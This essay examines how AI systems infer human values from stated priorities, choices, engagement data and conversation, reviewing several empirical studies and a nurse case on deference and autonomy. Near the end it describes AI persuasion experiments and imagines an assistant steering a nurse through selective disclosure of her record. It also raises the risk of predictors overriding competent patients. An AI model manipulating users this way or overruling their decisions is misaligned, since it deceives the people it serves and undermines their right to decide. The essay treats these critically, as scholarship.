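A system that relies on people's statements assumes that they know what they prefer, can put it into words, and use those words in roughly the sense the system gives them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

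Developers commonly train chatbots on choices by asking people to compare two answers to the same prompt. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 0.88. The developers look for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. This method assumes that a single scale can rank everything people compare. It also treats choosing the lower-scoring answer as a random slip, though it might be a habit the person would like to break. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison doesn't show why someone preferred an answer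 or how strongly, and that this kind of training treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike.

Many researchers then treat the preferences as values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 82 per cent let preferences stand in for values, and that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They searched for papers that cite four well-known studies, mostly about training AI on human feedback, so they were likely to find a lot of preference-based research. However common the substitution is, it leaves out the lasting concern and the feeling that valuing involves.

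### Thirteen lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people's instructions or their choices give an AI a better idea of what they prefer. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed prize and a chance of a bigger one. Each participant then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Their bonus could depend on what the AI chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

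The researchers set up two agents for each participant, both using the model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received only the 13 choices and the other only the written instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. An agent's match rate was the share of these new choices that it predicted correctly.

Agents given past choices had an average match rate of 74 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for those given written instructions. The difference is statistically reliable but is less than half a choice in 13. An agent with no information about the participant reached 65 per cent, so neither input helped very much. Two past choices were enough for an agent to do as well as one given written instructions, as long as they weren't easy choices that most people would make the same way.

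The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each participant's choices, agents that followed them reached 73 per cent. Claude's instructions were about six times as long as the participants' and mentioned expected value much more often, whereas participants tended to write about the highest prize and the chance of winning it.

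Some preferences may also be harder to describe than others. A person may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. This violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, because the second pair of options divides both chances by four and changes nothing else. Each additional inconsistency of this kind was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the match rate for instructions, but only 2.6 points for choices.

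Participants also had to pick between an agent that used their choices and one that used their instructions. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is not reliably better than chance. Although 82 per cent picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were often wrong. People who picked the agent that used their instructions expected it to do better, but on average the one that used their choices did. People who picked the agent that used their choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the difference.

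Morris and colleagues found that people can report quite accurately what influenced their choices between homes, which looks more favourable to self-knowledge than this result. But their participants only had to rate nine named attributes, while the participants here had to work out for themselves what was worth mentioning.

The scoring also favours choices, because it treats a person's later choices as the correct answers. Suppose a man knows that he is drawn to long shots and instructs the agent not to gamble with his money. If he then gambles in the next round, an agent that followed his instructions gets a low score. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices diverge. AI models also handle such conflicts differently. When an agent had both instructions and choices to go on and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed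 the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time.

### Angry posts

Choices can be more misleading on social media, where people make them quickly and companies use them to decide what to show next. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter in February 2023, when it ranked posts by how likely a user was to like them, reply to them, linger on them and so on. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see posts like each one.

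Overall, users rated the posts that Twitter's ranking selected only slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated the political posts it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. The selected posts also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. Anyone who judged by time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

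Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's posts, about twenty per person, by what the person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With so few posts to choose from, it is hard to know what would happen on a whole platform, but the result suggests that people's considered preferences can be one-sided too.

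Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feed with people's values, which Milli and colleagues hadn't measured. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about the values in Schwartz's theory and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to fit the users' stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted tended to conflict with users' stated values, with a correlation of −0.15, although in a replication the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

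People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of the same. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and only 149 participants provided usable data on likes, reposts and replies. If the explanation is right, the replies are good evidence of what people value, but the algorithm uses them wrongly. On Helm's account, caring about something includes being angry at whoever threatens it. A nurse who writes a furious reply to a post mocking her patients shows that she cares about them, not that she wants to read more posts like it.

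### Factual answers and long ones

Stated priorities are also easy to misinterpret. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, the public dataset from late 2023 that also contains the 1,500 descriptions of how an AI should behave. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers have each of seven attributes, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then had about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four AI models answered the same message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

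To find out whether people rewarded what they had said was important, Chen and colleagues had to measure how factual, safe or creative each answer was. They started with simple features of the text, counting numbers and capitalised words such as names to measure factuality, and phrases expressing caution to measure safety. If ratings matched stated priorities on this measure, people who put facts first would give more credit for names and numbers.

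On average, people gave almost no extra credit to answers with the attributes they had said were important to them. When someone rated an attribute one standard deviation more important, each standard deviation increase in the matching text feature went with only an extra 0.09 rating points, which could easily be chance. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, although the survey hadn't asked about length.

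The result changed when the researchers used *other* participants' judgments to measure how strong a model was on each attribute. People who cared more about facts did give higher ratings to models that others found factual. The corresponding figure was 0.93 when the researchers tested this measure alone, and 0.85 when they tested it with the others. The match disappeared when they paired each priority with a different attribute, so it wasn't just due to some models being better at everything.

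So the same ratings can suggest that people ignore their stated priorities or that they act on them, depending on how the attributes are measured. The text features were mostly poor measures of what people had in mind. Answers with more names and numbers hardly seemed more factual to readers, whereas longer answers did. However, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a full explanation. Other people's perceptions are averages over many answers, which may make them a steadier measure, and models that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the rest.

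An assistant could make the same mistake with the nurse by measuring patient care in hours at the bedside. If by patient care she mainly means safe, properly staffed wards, she could take the management post for her patients' sake, and the assistant would count it as a choice against them.

People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this. Someone who said they chose an answer because it was helpful usually did find it helpful, but their reason revealed little about which features of the text made it seem so. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know their evaluations better than they know what causes those evaluations.

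None of this helped much in predicting which answers a particular person would prefer. A model with no personal information put 65.8 per cent of pairs in the right order. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and the most useful personal information added only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better general model. People differed consistently, for example in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to estimate these differences well for any individual. Chen and colleagues note that *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later, also found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

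### The value behind a choice

The nurse's three job moves all brought more money and fewer hours with patients, so the assistant can't tell from her record whether she was seeking the money, avoiding the patients, or after something else that came with both. To find out, it would need to know how she responds to an offer that separates the two, such as a better-paid job with more patient contact.

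*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test nine language models. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialize in family medicine. An assistant that wrongly inferred that the patient prefers family medicine would keep recommending family doctors, including ones who explain very little.

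In the test, a model reads up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. Across these choices, a value always appears with the same superficial feature. For example, the user always prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or a justice-promoting one that writes formally.

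The models' predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better or worse. It is also hard to call these predictions wrong, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and a user might care more about formal writing than about avoiding harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. They checked that people could tell which option expressed which value, but this doesn't show what people would infer from the 40 choices alone.

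They also define deep values, following Frankfurt, as things people "want to want". But the test classifies values by their content, so justice and tradition count as deep and writing style counts as shallow. Since the user is imaginary, there are no real higher-order desires to check this classification against. The test is better evidence of what these models assumed when the choices were ambiguous. If the nurse's last three jobs had all been at large hospitals, an assistant that made the same assumption might recommend another large hospital.

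### A month of small talk

Besides stated priorities and records of choices, an AI can look for values in ordinary conversation, where people mention their moods, worries and small decisions without being asked what they value. Cassam thinks people use similar evidence about themselves. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot called Day over about a month. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend, with no mention of values. Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and an AI answered the same questions on their behalf using only the conversations.

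On a six-point scale, 63.6 per cent of the AI's answers were within one point of the person's own. Random guesses would be that close between a third and half of the time. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the chart based on their own answers and five preferred the AI's. By the end, 13 of the 20 thought that AI can understand human values.

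For some people who preferred the AI's chart, the AI seems to have corrected for how they filled in the questionnaire more than for ignorance of their values. One said she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that she would give stronger answers if she took it again.

The AI also tended to assume that people didn't value what they hadn't talked about. One man had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. His silence is weak evidence, because people who feel safe have little reason to bring up national security with a chatbot, even if they value it. The AI could also read too much into what people did mention. It treated one participant's remark about a cheap but good kebab as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.

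When the first man read the AI's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have discovered that he cared less about security than he had thought, reconsidered and changed his mind, or simply given in to a fluent explanation. Yun and colleagues attribute his reaction to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That seems most likely, since the only evidence the AI had offered him was his own silence. An AI therefore can't confirm its account of someone's values just by asking whether they agree with it.

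The participants were 23 years old on average and came from the researchers' own networks, so older people with more settled lives might have reacted differently. The study was also designed to test how people judged the AI's account, not whether the account was right.

### What the results show about values

Like the psychological studies of self-knowledge, these studies had to use a proxy for what people really value. Ellis and Huang used later choices, but an agent could predict all of them without knowing what the person would be sorry to lose. Yun and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues asked about values directly, which comes closer to measuring them, but an accurate AI would look mistaken if a person was wrong about her own values.

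The results show that an AI needs to interpret both kinds of evidence before drawing conclusions about values. A reply can be an endorsement or a protest, and a priority for factual answers can mean different things to different people. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, as shown by the models that read 40 choices instead of 5.

Correct predictions don't remove the need for interpretation either. If the assistant predicts that the nurse will take the management post and she does, the prediction is right whatever her reason. But if a bedside job came up a year later at her old salary, good advice would depend on whether she had wanted the higher income for its own sake, needed it to pay her debts, or hoped to help more patients as a manager.

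## What authority a person's account of their values should have for an AI

Even if the assistant could predict with certainty that the nurse would take the management post, it would have no right to accept the post for her, because the decision is hers. A person's account of what she values can therefore have two kinds of authority. It can be evidence of her values, which other evidence may outweigh, or it can be an exercise of her right to decide.

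Voting shows the difference between treating what a person says as evidence and treating it as her decision. If a pollster asks a woman how she will vote, her answer is evidence, and the pollster may reasonably discount it after learning that she gives money to the other party. When she casts her ballot, officials count it as marked, even if they strongly suspect she prefers the other candidate. They might reject the ballot because she wasn't entitled to vote, but not because they have better information about her preferences.

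Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, finds a similar division within autonomy. One concern, authenticity, is that a person's life should fit her deep commitments. The other, sovereignty, is that she should control what is hers to control. In one of Schwan's examples, Hugo has recently started a low-carb diet. Someone picking up his lunch asks by text whether he wants a salad or a hoagie sandwich, and he chooses the hoagie. The salad fits his diet better, but Schwan thinks it would normally be wrong to get him the salad instead.

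In medicine, a patient's decision usually determines her treatment if she has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand the relevant information, appreciate her situation, reason about her options and communicate a choice. A person could do all this and still be wrong about whether she values patient care more than income, so her right to decide doesn't depend on judging her own values accurately. Schwan thinks, though, that capable people tend to choose in line with their commitments, and that this helps explain why capacity matters. He also warns that always deferring to capable patients can mean ignoring cases where respecting their decisions conflicts with honoring their commitments. If he is right, a strong case that someone is acting against her commitments can be a reason to question her decision, but she still has the right to make it.

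The right also covers only some questions. The nurse can settle whether to apply for the post and what to aim for from now on, but she can't settle what she has cared about for the past eleven years just by saying so.

### The nurse's answer as evidence

Suppose the assistant treats her yes purely as evidence and starts at even odds that she values patient care more than income. The figures here are invented. The assistant estimates that the probability of her saying yes is 0.7 if she values care more and 0.3 if she doesn't. It estimates that the probability of her record of job moves and overtime is 0.2 if she values care more and 0.8 if she doesn't.

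Suppose also that the answer and the record are independent given the truth. This means that if the assistant already knew what she valued, her record would tell it nothing more about what she was likely to say. It can then multiply the figures:

- She values care more: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07
- She doesn't: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12

The probability that she values care more is 0.07 divided by the total of 0.19, or about 0.37. Her answer alone would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, and the record alone would have lowered it to 0.2. The record outweighs her answer because it is four times as likely if she doesn't value care more, while her yes is only about 2.3 times as likely if she does.

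The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates. If the assistant learns that the nurse is heavily in debt, it might decide that even a nurse who put patients first would probably have a record like hers, and raise the 0.2 to 0.6. The probability then becomes 0.64.

The assistant can also go wrong by counting related evidence as independent. If it gave each of her three job moves the odds it had given the whole record, and treated them as separate evidence, the probability would fall to about 0.04, even though the same debts could explain all three moves. It would make the opposite mistake if it asked her again the next morning and counted a second yes as new evidence. That would raise the original 0.37 to 0.58, and a third yes would raise it to 0.76, although she would have told the assistant nothing new.

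### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that her values were fixed before she answered. If her yes was a commitment, she may have been making up her mind as she spoke, and 0.37 is at best an estimate of what she valued until then. It might help explain why she left her last job but be a poor guide to which job she should apply for next.

A low probability also doesn't distinguish a nurse who is wrong about herself from one who is failing to live up to what she cares about, though they need different help. The first might be happier if she stopped feeling guilty and took the better-paid post. The second might want the assistant to help her resist it, perhaps by working out how to clear her debts on a ward nurse's pay.

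The calculation also doesn't settle who may act on the result. If the figure were 0.05 instead of 0.37, the assistant would have more reason to raise the matter with her, but no more right to accept the post for her. As Moran suggests, what a person thinks is her business, even when someone else can guess it.

Much AI research leaves little room for this point. Smart and colleagues describe Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique of the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. If all of this were true, an AI that knew the nurse's preferences well enough would have no reason to consult her. But she may be asking which of her preferences to keep, and she can't answer that by working out how to satisfy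 the ones she has.

### When words and record conflict

On the deliberative view, the assistant should follow her words when she is deciding what to do next. It shouldn't average them with her record, because she isn't offering a measurement. However, Moran allows others to demand that a person who keeps changing her mind consider that fact, so the assistant may bring up the job moves and ask what would prevent a fourth. If her yes seemed hasty, it can also ask again, as long as it gives her something to think about, such as what she would miss on the wards. Just repeating the question would treat her answer as a measurement to check.

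Inferentialists would have the assistant follow the stronger evidence, which on the invented figures is the record. But the nurse has evidence the assistant lacks, including how she felt each time she handed in her notice. Before relying on 0.37, the assistant should show her the record and ask her to explain it, since an explanation like the debts can change the figures a great deal. If she can't explain the record at all, an inferentialist has no special reason to prefer her words.

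Schwitzgebel would probably object that the calculation starts by giving even odds to two answers, when neither is simply true if the nurse's dispositions are mixed. The assistant would do better to describe the mixture, for example that she tends to change jobs for money but stays late for frightened patients. It should give more weight to how she lives than to what she says. But job moves and overtime are a small part of how she lives, so it would still have to ask her about the rest.

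All three views therefore give the assistant a reason to show her the evidence, but they differ on what follows if she studies it and still says yes. For Moran, she has then committed herself, and others can hold her to it. For Cassam, her second yes is better evidence than her first because she has considered the record, though she may just be defending herself. Schwitzgebel would give her some credit for meaning it and wait to see whether she lived differently.

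What an assistant should do depends largely on the task, so it doesn't have to settle this disagreement first. If it is helping her write an application, it should go by what she has decided. If she asks whether she is likely to stay on a ward for five years, it should tell her her record suggests not, even if she has just said patients come first. If it is sorting two hundred job adverts overnight, it can't consult her about each one, so it has to use its best estimate. She should then be able to see how it ranked them and change the ranking.

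### Patients who can't be asked

Doctors often have to decide for someone who can't say what she wants. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who suffered a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to go on living like this.

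In such cases, relatives usually try to choose as the patient would have chosen. When it isn't clear which treatment is medically best, they guess right only slightly more often than chance. Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on material about the patient, such as her emails, health records, social media posts and questionnaire answers, and asking it what she would want. In a later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they report that other researchers have built a similar prototype with different machine-learning methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent, at least as high as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

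S can no longer settle anything, so a judgment about S's values has to rely more on evidence than one about the nurse's. But some critics deny that a correct prediction is enough. The philosopher Mainz points out that people can have preferences about how others work out their preferences. A patient might not want doctors to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if they would infer correctly. Earp and colleagues answer that people could decide in advance whether to use the predictor and which sources to exclude. This is a good answer because it lets patients use their right to settle the matter while they still can.

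In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) argues that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than giving them the treatment they would have wanted. If that were enough, a doctor with good reason to think a competent patient would prefer a placebo could give one secretly. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that a competent patient's current choices have clear priority. They say doctors should turn to advance instructions only when the patient can't choose, and to the patient's inferred values only when there are no such instructions.

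That reply deals with the placebo, but anyone who gives it also concedes that an accurate prediction can't replace a choice the patient is able to make. Annoni still thinks predictors might be worth developing, because using them could honour a patient's identity and relieve her family of some of the burden.

It is also unclear whether a predictor should identify the choice the patient would make or the choice that best fits her commitments. Schwan raised this question, and Earp and colleagues prefer the second option. They imagine a patient who would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles, and think doctors shouldn't withhold the drip for that reason once he is incapacitated. This seems right if the fear conflicted with everything else he cared about.

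The same reasoning is much riskier when the person is awake and competent. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023), a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, raises the possibility that predictors could lead doctors to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, though its author doesn't advocate this. Anyone who overruled a patient this way would have to distinguish a lapse from a value, and people tend to see the traits they approve of as someone's "true self". An assistant with this tendency might treat the nurse's wish for more money as a lapse, even though she had thought about it for months.

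### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that doctors and relatives would be better off without a model's prediction of what a patient would want. If the patient's messages and records contain statements that bear on the treatment, the people deciding should read those statements. If there are no such statements, the model will fill the gap with what people in general tend to say, perhaps in the patient's own style, which makes a guess look like testimony. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant words and presents them unchanged, with their date, source and context. A remark about never wanting to live on a machine may have been a joke or may be twenty years old, and training a model on it removes the information that would show this.

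The dilemma is less sharp than it looks, because a person's many small choices can reveal a value that no single statement of theirs expresses. A search for what the nurse has written about money might find nothing, even though her job changes are informative. Choosing which passages to display also requires judging which are relevant. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could give its reasons, for example by citing an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. His family could then read the email for themselves. This would combine the two proposals fairly well, provided the model based its prediction on the email and didn't just find a quotation to fit.

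There is a further reason to show the evidence to someone who can examine it herself. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that she values income more, and she believes this because the assistant is usually right. She may now know something about herself, but only as the patient in therapy knows of her anger, without the first-person knowledge that Doyle describes. She couldn't say what about the money matters to her, or how much would be enough, without asking the assistant.

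If the assistant instead lays out the three job moves side by side, she may remember that she was afraid of losing her flat before the first one and was bored before the third. She might recognise a concern with money that she had preferred not to notice, or she might correct the assistant. But someone like Cora, who double-checks her blue-eyed colleague's arithmetic, may look at the evidence and conclude only that she is careful. In that case, it would be better to tell her than to leave her unaware.

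### When asking changes the answer

An assistant that asks people about their values can also change those values. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how far a chatbot moved people's opinions about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Some of the 3,160 people in the experiment spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view when the subject came up. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, that is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

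A conversation about what someone values resembles the open argument in that the person gives the subject her full attention, but the assistant isn't meant to argue for anything. Values may also be harder to move than opinions about a policy that many people have rarely considered. The result therefore doesn't show how much an even-handed interview would change the nurse's answer, but it is a good reason not to assume the effect is negligible, especially when the comparison is close, as it is between patient care and income.

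People may also resist less when they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against each participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so there is no point in trying to change it. If the assistant told the nurse that her record suggested she put pay first, she might not dispute it, even though she would have argued with a colleague. It might help if the assistant said what would change its estimate, and then revised it when she mentioned her debts.

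The more an assistant knows about someone, the better it can steer her. Yun and colleagues found that some participants welcomed the AI's account of their values as a "third-person mirror", but they warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect her. An assistant paid for by a recruitment agency could give the nurse a false picture of herself without telling her anything untrue, by showing her only those parts of her record that favoured the management post.

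Whether the nurse's changed answer is a problem depends on why the assistant asked. If it wanted to know what she valued before they spoke, the conversation has contaminated the evidence, and it should have written down her first answer before showing her anything. If it was helping her decide what to care about, a change may be what she needed. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By that standard, the assistant may show the nurse her whole record and let it change her mind.

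It can be hard to tell during a conversation whether this has happened. The assistant could wait a few weeks and ask her a neutral question about the post, without reminding her of what she said. If she now says that she wants the higher pay for two years, until her debts are gone, and can explain why without repeating the assistant's phrases, she has probably made up her own mind. If she says only that the assistant showed her she was that sort of person, it should ask her what she thinks of the job.
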